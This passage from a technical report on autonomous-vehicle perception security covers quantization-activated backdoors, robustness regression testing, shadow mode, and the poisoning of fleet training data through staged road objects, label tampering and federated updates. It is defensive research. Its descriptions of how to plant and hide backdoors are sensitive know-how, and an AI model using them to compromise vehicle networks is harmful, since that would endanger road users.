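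Testing the vehicle's own engine is the most obvious defence, and it catches attacks that ruin accuracy or change the label of every image. It doesn't reliably catch backdoors, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five scanning methods on two networks with ordinary backdoors, which work in every number format. At full precision, one method, Neural Cleanse, found both backdoors and the other four found neither. At 8 bits, all five missed both, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. Two networks are a small sample, but the result gives no reason to trust a scan that finds no backdoor.

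Many scanners need gradients or 32-bit activations, which a finished 8-bit file doesn't provide. Ma and colleagues add that a developer would have to inspect every quantized version separately. On their desktop computer, one 8-bit network took about 6 seconds per image, so 50,000 images would have taken about 83 hours. A carmaker can avoid this delay by testing on the vehicle's chip, but it still needs a scanner that works on 8-bit networks.

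Exact verification of the quantized network is valid even if an attacker chose the weights. But it is too slow for a full-size detector, and it could rule out a sticker attack only if the perturbation set included stickers of every relevant size, pattern and position.

### Controlling the weights and the tools

A carmaker that trains its own network from random starting weights removes the malicious supplier from most of these scenarios. If it starts from a downloaded network, retraining all the layers helps considerably. In Hong and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, this reduced the 8-bit backdoor's success rate to 11%, roughly chance. Retraining only the last layer for a new task was not enough, because the new network still put 70% of images with the trigger into a single class, though not the one the attacker had chosen.

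Retraining was less effective against the backdoors activated by compilation. Their success rates fell from 100% to 24% and 18% on two CIFAR-10 networks, where chance is about 10%, and to 5% on a network with 100 classes, where chance is about 1%.

The quantization tool needs protection as well. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attacker who receives a clean network and controls only its quantization. The resulting backdoor can work almost 100% of the time at 8 bits, but the attack is stronger at 4 bits, where the rounding steps are larger. Retraining the original network wouldn't help, because the attacker adds the backdoor afterwards.

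A carmaker that keeps the original weights can compare them with the converted ones. If the tool rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 should become 0.14, so 0.12 would be suspicious. This check takes little computation, but it can also flag legitimate methods that round some weights the other way to preserve accuracy. Neither this check nor the file hashes that UN Regulation 156 requires can detect a backdoor that the supplier designed to activate under normal rounding.

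### Varying the quantization

These backdoors depend on particular rounding errors, so a carmaker can try to disrupt them by changing the weights slightly before conversion. Ma and colleagues recommend adding random noise, which removed their own backdoor. Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors, but their 8-bit backdoor still worked about 98% of the time, so random noise is not a dependable defence against an unknown attack.

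Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a directed change instead. They quantize the network once, record how far each weight moved, and shift the original weights in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

new weight = w − α × (quantized w − w)

With steps of 0.02, a weight of 0.131 normally rounds up to 0.14, a change of 0.009. If α is 0.2, the new weight is 0.1292, which rounds down to 0.12. A weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1364 and still rounds to 0.14. The method thus mainly changes the rounding of weights that were close to the midpoint between two steps.

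Yang and colleagues report that this method reduced backdoor success to nearly zero at 8 and 4 bits on three types of image classifier, with little loss of accuracy. The result may be optimistic, because their procedure picks, from the values of α that preserve accuracy, the one with the lowest attack success rate, which a carmaker can't measure without knowing the trigger. The method also assumes a trustworthy quantization tool and doesn't remove backdoors that already work at full precision.

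Any such change also produces new weights that an old certificate doesn't cover, so the carmaker should make the change before verification and then keep the weights and scales fixed.

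## Whether retraining preserves robustness input by input

A retrained network can be more robust on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled. Suppose a carmaker attacks both versions on the same 1,000 test images. The old network is robust on 500 of them and the new one on 550:

| | New network robust | New network not robust |
|---|---|---|
| Old network robust | 460 | 40 |
| Old network not robust | 90 | 410 |

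The update makes the network robust on 90 new images, but it loses robustness on 40 of the original 500. The average would still rise from 50% to 55% if the update had lost none of the original images and gained 50, or lost 450 and gained 500. If most of the 40 lost images show pedestrians at dusk, the update could make the car more dangerous despite the better average.

### Counting negative flips

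*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all test images that the old network classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, instead divides the same count by the number of inputs the old model got right. The 40 lost images are 4% by the first definition and 8% by the second, so anyone setting a limit on flips has to state which definition applies.

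Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to robustness in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They count a robustness negative flip when an attack on the old network finds no harmful perturbation within the allowed radius but a separate attack on the new network finds one.

This count depends on how well the attack works. If the attack misses a perturbation that fools the old network, the tester may count a flip even though the old network was never robust on that image. If it misses one that fools the new network, a real flip goes unnoticed. Attacking the old network twice from different random starting points gives a rough estimate of how many apparent flips are due to chance.

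### Positive-congruent training

Flips occur even when training runs differ only by chance. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses balance, 5.2% of the images are negative flips.

Their remedy, positive-congruent training, penalizes the new network for moving away from the old network's scores. In the main experiments, the penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old network classified correctly. For two ResNet-18 networks, the method reduced flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. In a test closer to a fleet update, the new network had twice as many training images as the old one. Flips fell from 3.98% to 2.85%, but the new network's error rate rose from 23.65% to 24.77%.

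According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), adding classes in an update narrows the margins between existing classes, so a slight shift in the decision boundary can flip even confident predictions. A detector retrained to recognize electric scooters could therefore miss some cyclists it previously detected.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

Angioni and colleagues start from a network that is already more robust than the old one, called the source, and fine-tune it on attacked images. For each attacked image, the loss is

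γ × E + α × D(new, source) + β × c × D(new, old)

E is the ordinary classification loss, and D is half the sum of the squared differences between two networks' scores. The factor c is 1 if the old network classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. The second term preserves the source's improvements, and the third keeps the new network close to the old one where the old one withstood the attack.

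Let α be 0.5, β 0.4 and γ 0.1. On an attacked image, the scores for "pedestrian" and "road" are 2 and 1 in the new network, 2.5 and 1 in the source, and 3 and 1 in the old network. The three terms are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, so most of the loss comes from the distance to the old network. If the old network had failed on this image, the third term would be zero.

The experiments use seven published CIFAR-10 networks, M1 to M7, ordered from least to most robust. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the networks using a fast one-step attack, then tested them on 2,000 images with AutoPGD, a stronger gradient attack. AutoPGD ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels. Simply replacing a network with a more robust one caused robustness flips on roughly 2% to 6% of the images.

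They then chose the ten updates with the most robustness flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness. In the table, "replaced" means installing the source unchanged, and "tuned" means fine-tuning it with the new loss. Robust error is the share of images misclassified under attack.

| Update | Robust error: old | Replaced | Tuned | Robustness flips: replaced | Tuned | Accuracy flips: replaced | Tuned |
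|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 40.45% | 6.30% | 6.00% | 3.34% | 2.30% |
| M4 to M5 | 40.90% | 40.65% | 41.55% | 5.45% | 5.60% | 3.58% | 1.76% |
| M1 to M5 | 44.15% | 40.65% | 40.50% | 5.40% | 4.55% | 4.09% | 2.52% |
| M3 to M4 | 41.55% | 40.90% | 40.90% | 5.35% | 4.60% | 3.00% | 1.68% |
| M2 to M5 | 44.05% | 40.65% | 40.45% | 5.25% | 4.85% | 3.27% | 2.27% |
| M2 to M3 | 44.05% | 41.55% | 41.90% | 5.15% | 5.05% | 3.85% | 3.29% |
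| M5 to M7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 36.50% | 4.95% | 4.65% | 2.39% | 1.45% |
| M3 to M7 | 41.55% | 36.70% | 37.55% | 4.15% | 4.35% | 1.66% | 1.21% |
| M6 to M7 | 39.45% | 36.70% | 37.80% | 4.00% | 5.00% | 1.35% | 1.10% |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 37.15% | 3.25% | 2.80% | 2.12% | 1.11% |

On average, replacement lowered the robust error by 3.02 percentage points and fine-tuning lowered it by 2.73, about a tenth less. With fine-tuning, accuracy flips fell by about a third, but robustness flips fell by only 0.18 points on average, or about 4 images in 2,000, and rose in three of the ten updates.

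Angioni and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the alternatives. It clearly outperforms positive-congruent training, which increased robustness flips by 11 points on average and in one update raised the robust error to 84%. But the evidence that it causes fewer robustness flips than simply installing the more robust network is weak. These updates replace one independently developed network with another, so they don't show how many flips occur when a carmaker fine-tunes its existing detector on new fleet images.

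### Why replaying old attacks flatters the new version

A carmaker may keep a collection of images that fooled earlier versions of a network and test each new version on them. If every stored image fooled the old network, the old network scores 0% and the new one can't do worse, so the test can only show gains. It misses negative flips, which occur on images where attacks on the old network failed.

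The gains can also be misleading, because an attack's perturbations are fitted to one network's weaknesses. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50,000 images made with the DeepFool attack. The retrained network classified 90% of the attacked test images correctly. When they ran DeepFool again on the retrained network, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before retraining.

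Retraining can help against some attacks. In the same study, it reduced the success rate of a weaker attack, which adds one fixed pattern to every image, from 82% to 13%, even when the attacker made a new pattern. Testing with a new attack was the only way to distinguish this real improvement from the apparent one.

A stored attack can become less effective after retraining even if nobody tried to make the network more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks worked less often on a copy trained with a different random seed. Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made for the pedestrian detector YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, but patches made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. A carmaker that switched from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and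 tested only with old patches would see far fewer attacks succeed, but a patch made for the new detector might undo that improvement.

A detector trained against adversarial patches still needs to be tested with new ones. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained YOLOv10 on patches and then made new patches against the retrained detector. Over several rounds, the hardened detectors only partly recovered the performance they had with plain grey patches. Making one patch took about 3.5 hours on a single graphics card, so making four for each release would take about 14 hours, which a carmaker could easily manage.

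Stored attacks are still worth keeping. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that attacks made on another network are good at exposing gradient masking. If a stored image fools the new engine but the fresh attack fails on the same image, the fresh attack is too weak.

### A regression test for robustness

The test needs a fixed set of images that developers never use for training. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that of nine papers that retrained a network, seven tested it on the images used to generate the retraining data, which can exaggerate the improvement. A fleet image that prompted the update belongs in the training set, so the test needs other images of similar situations.

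For each image, the tester attacks both versions of the network with the same radius and number of steps, and also tries the stored attacks. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails. Since 8-bit engines hinder gradient attacks, the tester should also attack the full-precision networks and run the resulting images on the engines.

The two versions see the same images, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test, as given in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), uses only the b images gained and the c images lost:

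χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 90 gained and 40 lost, χ² is 49² / 130 = 18.5. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference this large would occur about twice in 100,000 tests, so the new network is almost certainly more robust on average. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of images needed to detect an improvement. If the versions differ on 13% of images, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about 320 images. A 1-point improvement requires about 8,000.

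McNemar's test doesn't limit losses, because an update that gains 200 images and loses 100 still passes. The test plan therefore needs a separate limit on losses and should require proof that the new version stays below it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new version is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks an update only when there is statistical proof that it exceeds the tolerance would release this version 56% of the time. A rule that requires proof that the update is within the tolerance would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

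In the example with 40 flips in 1,000 images, the measured flip rate is 4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 5.2% at 95% confidence, so the update would fail a 5% limit. Pedestrians, cyclists and night scenes need their own limits, because under a single limit improvements elsewhere could offset losses in these groups. Each group also needs enough images to test its limit.

### When the driving policy depends on the old perception network

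A new perception network can pass all these tests and still disrupt the components that use its output. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied an end-to-end driving system whose perception network passes a compact internal representation of the scene to a driving policy. They retrained the perception network with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, and left the policy unchanged.

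The new perception network mapped the surroundings almost as well as the old one, with an overlap between predicted and true maps of 0.586, compared with 0.593 before. But its internal representation was different, so the policy could not use it correctly. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for unsafe driving, fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

Li and colleagues compared several remedies. One, called "stitching", inserts a small converter between the new perception network and the old policy. The table gives the driving scores.

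| Change in perception | No remedy | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensor setup | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real instead of simulated data | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

For the new sensor setup, convolutional stitching took 0.91 hours and retraining the policy took 22.18 hours. All the scores come from one simulated manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, and none of the tests involved attacks. Fine-tuning the old perception network would probably change its representation less than training from random weights, so a typical fleet update may do less damage.

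Systems with separate, clearly defined components can have a similar problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, improved a network that estimates depth from two cameras, reducing its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The average precision of one car detector that used these estimates fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even after they retrained the detector. The depth estimates had improved at close range but worsened further away, where most of the cars were. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) found that replacing modules in robots caused gains and losses that cancelled out in the average. A regression test should therefore include the complete driving system and compare results scenario by scenario.

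### Shadow mode

Carmakers can also try a new version on the road without letting it control the car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as shadow mode, in which the new system records what it would have done while the old one continues to act. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose shadow mode for mass-produced vehicles, as a way of selecting data. The overview's list of triggers for selecting data includes conflicting results from different cameras for the same object and detections that suddenly disappear.

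Shadow mode suits finding accuracy flips because a flip can occur only where the two versions disagree, so staff need to label only those images. But 10,000 cars that each record one hour at 30 images a second produce about 1.1 billion images. If the versions disagree on one in 1,000, staff would still have about 1.1 million images to label, so the carmaker would have to label only a sample.

Shadow mode tests few deliberate attacks, because they are rare in ordinary traffic, and it doesn't flag a pedestrian whom both versions miss, because it looks for disagreements. The new version doesn't control the car, so shadow mode also can't show the effects of its decisions, such as braking too late and ending up closer to the car in front. There seem to be no published measurements of how many robustness flips shadow mode finds.

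### What tests and proofs can each establish

Regression tests work on a full-size detector running as a compiled engine, which no current proof method can handle. They can cover patches, rain, box coordinates and the behaviour of the driving policy. They can also show that the network is no longer robust on a given image, whereas a failed proof doesn't establish whether robustness has been lost.

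Only a proof can establish that an image is still robust after retraining, because a better attack could later expose a failure that the regression test missed. For a small network such as a speed-limit classifier, a carmaker can seek such a proof after each update, either from scratch or by reusing parts of the previous proof.

Running the attack and the verifier on the same images also checks the proof. If an attack succeeds on the compiled engine within a radius that the verifier certified for the full-precision network, either the verifier is wrong or quantization and compilation have changed the network's decision.

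## Whether fleet data can be poisoned before retraining

An attacker who can't supply the network might still compromise it through the images used for retraining. Poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the network learns something the attacker wants, such as a backdoor. Unlike the backdoors that conversion activates, a backdoor learned this way usually works in every number format. Researchers have created such backdoors with about 3% poisoned data, but the attackers in their experiments could edit labels or image files, which someone who only places objects on a road can't do.

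### What triggers an upload

Cars in the fleet data loop usually send short recordings of selected events. According to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, the company started collecting recordings from consenting drivers in Germany on 1 April 2026. A warning from the emergency brake assistant or an obstacle such as a lost object triggers a recording of up to 120 seconds. Volkswagen Group also lists full braking by the driver and sudden evasive manoeuvres as triggers. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes the company's fleet-learning clips as opt-in.

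*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes a more flexible trigger. To collect images of tyres lying on the road, Tesla would train a small classifier on perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples and send it to the cars. The classifier scores each image using values from a middle layer of the driving network. If the score is high enough, the car uploads the image. In one version, the car uploads at most once every 30 minutes. Tesla's cars may work differently from the patented design.

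An outsider can set off such triggers by leaving a tyre on a busy road or braking hard beside a chosen object. Someone who controls a car's software could also upload edited images. BMW encrypts its recordings in the car and during transmission, but this doesn't stop an attacker from editing an image before the car encrypts it.

### Selection, labelling and release

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. The company's search tool finds recurring failures, generates a possible cause and retrieves similar scenes to test it. The tool probably wouldn't flag a single staged scene, but the same object staged in many places could look like a real weakness. A simulator then turns a handful of examples into many variations of lighting, weather and position, and it might do the same with a staged scene.

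Both people and models label fleet data. Tesla recruits staff to label images from the fleet and requires no previous labelling experience, while Rivian labels its recordings automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that combines labelling models with automated quality checks. If the labels are correct, a staged object doesn't directly teach the network a wrong answer. To get the object labelled wrongly, an attacker would have to bribe a labeller, break into the label store or find an object that also fools the labelling model.

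Networks that learn to drive by imitation are more vulnerable to poisoning, because the car's own path can serve as the label. An attacker who swerves whenever a certain object is in view produces a harmful label without breaking into any system. The attacker would have to stage many drives, but the swerving itself could trigger the car to upload the data.

Correct labels might also be harmful. Suppose an attacker puts up cardboard pedestrians marked with a yellow stripe, and labellers correctly label them as boards. The network might learn that a yellow stripe means "not a pedestrian" and then miss a person wearing one. There seem to be no published tests of such an attack on fleet data.

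Manufacturers train the networks on their own computers. Rivian trains a large model there and then distils it into a smaller one for the car, according to Fortune (2025). Volkswagen Group delivers the improvements as software updates. The loop can run several times before a release, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that Tesla ran it seven times for one version of Autopilot, ending with a million ten-second videos. Each round gives an attacker another chance to plant scenes, and an intruder on the training servers could alter images, labels or weights directly.

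### How selecting rare scenes concentrates planted ones

Developers keep only a small part of what cars record. Driverless-car developer Motional selected 105 hours of rare scenes from 10,000 hours of driving, or about 1%. Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* contains kinds of scenes that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If planted scenes look rare, a filter for rare scenes keeps most of them while removing most ordinary scenes.

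Suppose a fleet records 10 million scenes, an attacker has staged 300 of them, and each filter keeps 90% of the staged scenes. These numbers are hypothetical except for the two selection rates.

| Training set | Ordinary scenes | Staged scenes | Staged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 9,999,700 | 300 | 0.003% |
| Filter keeps 1% of ordinary scenes | about 100,000 | 270 | 0.27% |
| Filter keeps 0.03% of ordinary scenes | about 3,000 | 270 | 8.3% |
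| The same 0.03%, added to 1 million older images | about 1,003,000 | 270 | 0.027% |

The strictest filter raises the staged share almost 3,000-fold, but mixing the filtered data with older data removes most of that increase. Developers often show the network rare scenes more frequently during training, which would raise the share again. If the newly selected scenes made up 20% of the images shown, staged scenes would make up about 1.7%.

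### Backdoors in lane detection

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues used two traffic cones as a backdoor trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, near the edge of the adjacent lane. The attack succeeded about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the training data poisoned. They also tested it on two real unmanned vehicles, and in one test the vehicle crossed the lane and hit a bush.

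The attacker is a data vendor or labelling service. In one version, the attacker adds cones to images and draws the lane labels in the wrong direction. The other version keeps the labels visually correct and exploits the shrinking of images before training. A simple method that shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps only one pixel in 16, so changing those pixels replaces the whole small image. Common methods read more pixels, but the attack can allow for this. A reviewer sees a right-hand bend correctly labelled "right", but the network trains on a small image of a left-hand bend with cones and the same label.

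That attack works with correct labels but requires control over individual pixels. An attacker could get this control by hacking a car, provided later processing didn't disturb the pixel pattern, but not by placing an object in front of an uncompromised car's camera.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an even stronger attacker, who has the original training data and knows which model the victim will use. The attacker calculates where in the image a trigger would have the most influence and uses an image generator to add a natural-looking object there, such as a cone or mud. The backdoor makes lanes disappear, shift or rotate. The paper reports an average success rate 10.87% higher than earlier attacks across four lane detection models.

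### Poisoning federated learning

With federated learning, the manufacturer can't inspect the training images, because the cars send back only weight changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) simulated 40 cars training a network to predict the car's path from a camera image. Four of the cars were malicious. The server picked 10 cars at random in each of 30 rounds, so about 70% of rounds included at least one malicious car.

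Each car had 60 new images per round. The label for each image was a 17-point path taken from the car's recorded motion, but attackers could rewrite their labels. They added a red square to 30% of their images and bent the last 5 points of the paths for those images to the right. On average, this poisoned about 3% of all training images.

The table shows the average path error under different server defences. Some defences test how an update affects the error on the server's own images, and others look for updates that differ from the rest or from a reference.

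| Defence | Ordinary images, no attack | Ordinary images, with backdoor | Images with red square, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| LFR (error) | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.31 |
| Loss Defense (error) | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion (error) | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| PCA Defense (difference) | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| Multi-Krum (difference) | 3.46 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| FLTrust (difference) | 3.04 | 3.01 | 3.40 |

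The square raised the error by only 2% to 13%, partly because the average includes the 12 points the attackers did not change. Garg and colleagues conclude that no defence stopped the backdoor. Even with Multi-Krum, the defence with the smallest increase in error, they saw the predicted path follow the trigger. Given a photograph of a person holding up a screen with the pattern, the network steered right instead of left, but this was a single demonstration.

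An attack designed to ruin the network was easier to stop. It raised the error to hundreds of billions without a defence, but two of the error-based defences kept it at about 3.

### Poisoned LiDAR data

LiDAR measures its surroundings with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 1,500 point clouds of each. To poison the data, they deleted a random half of the points from some clouds of one kind and kept the labels correct. With 40% of the clouds poisoned, their measure of attack success was 5.8%. It rose to 17.6% when they first trained a generative model on the poisoned data and then trained the classifier on that model's output.

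These percentages understate the damage because they are shares of all 600 test objects, including the 300 the attack did not target. Among the 300 targeted objects, the additional misses were about 12% without the generative model and 35% with it. This supports the concern that synthetic variations can amplify planted data. But a 40% poisoning rate is probably far higher than an outsider could achieve in a large fleet, and the point clouds came from computer-drawn shapes, not road scans. The experiment did not include a backdoor.

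This attacker comes closest to having no control over labels, but still needs control of the data files unless someone finds a physical way to make a LiDAR lose half its points.

### Known incidents

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) found no known poisoning incident involving automated vehicles in the media or earlier research. The newer studies discussed here report only experiments. The lack of known incidents is reassuring about crude sabotage, which would probably show up as poor accuracy before release. It is less reassuring about backdoors, because a network with a backdoor behaves normally until the backdoor is used.

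### Back-end servers under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks during development, production and use. Its annex of threats includes attacks on vehicles through back-end servers, whether by staff who abuse their access or by intruders who break in online or in person. It also lists the loss or compromise of vehicle data stored on servers.

An intruder who changes fleet images to plant a backdoor is using a server to attack vehicles, so these entries can reasonably cover training data. The regulation doesn't mention training data specifically, so a manufacturer might protect the server that sends out updates more carefully than the one that stores images. BMW keeps its recordings on separate systems and monitors access to them. It also shares recordings with suppliers and development partners, whose copies also need protection if they are used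 for training. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers and service providers, which would include a labelling company.

Staging an object doesn't require a break-in, so server security can't stop it. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess relevant risks beyond those listed in its annex, and an auditor could ask whether they considered staged scenes.

### Limits and provenance records

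Limiting uploads per vehicle reduces what a few hacked cars can contribute. The server has to enforce the limit, because a hacked car can ignore the 30-minute rule in its own software. Privacy measures make enforcement harder. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number shortly after an upload, and Tesla said in a statement quoted by WonderHowTo that nobody can search its system for clips from a specific car. If a carmaker later discovered a hacked car, it might be unable to find that car's other images. Counting each car's uploads before deleting the number would keep the limit enforceable. Replacing the number with a random code would also let the carmaker find a car's images later, but would protect privacy less than deletion.

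When hundreds of cars the attacker doesn't control each film the same staged object once, limiting how many scenes the carmaker keeps from each place helps, but a limit per vehicle doesn't. BMW already uses GPS positions to avoid duplicate recordings of a location. If the attacker in the example had staged objects at 10 places and the carmaker kept one scene from each, the share of staged scenes under the strictest filter would fall from 8.3% to 0.3%. Karpathy's patent instead describes collecting more images from a place once enough cars report it, and the server can request them from other cars nearby even when their classifiers detect nothing unusual.

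Provenance records show where each image came from, who labelled it and which network versions used it. They can reveal later changes to a file and help developers remove bad data and retrain. They can't show that a scene was natural, because an image of a deliberately placed tyre is still genuine and has a flawless record.

### Label checks and tests for triggers

A second labeller would probably catch lanes drawn in the wrong direction. If 3% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. If only 0.027% are wrong, the chance is about 5%, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers should also see the downscaled image that the network trains on, which would expose Han and colleagues' hidden cones.

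A network with a new backdoor can pass a regression test on old inputs without a single negative flip, because the old images don't contain the trigger. Han and colleagues chose an arrangement of two cones as their trigger after finding no such pattern in common traffic datasets. Fresh attacks that change each pixel slightly wouldn't create this trigger either. Better average accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the backdoored network had a slightly lower error on ordinary images than the clean one in four of the seven settings, though such small differences may be due to chance.

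Developers can search for triggers by inserting objects into test images and checking whether the network's output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a cone in the next lane shouldn't change the output from a right-hand bend to a left-hand one. With 50 objects and 20 positions, each background image needs 1,000 runs, or about 33 seconds at 30 runs a second. Testing every pair of different objects takes about 490,000 runs, or 4.5 hours per background. This search can find simple triggers but can't rule out all others, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe backdoor detection as an open problem.

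The newly selected scenes are a better place to look, because any planted ones must be among them. Stricter selection leaves fewer images to inspect. In the hypothetical fleet, the strictest filter leaves about 3,270 scenes, which one person could review in about 55 hours at one minute each.
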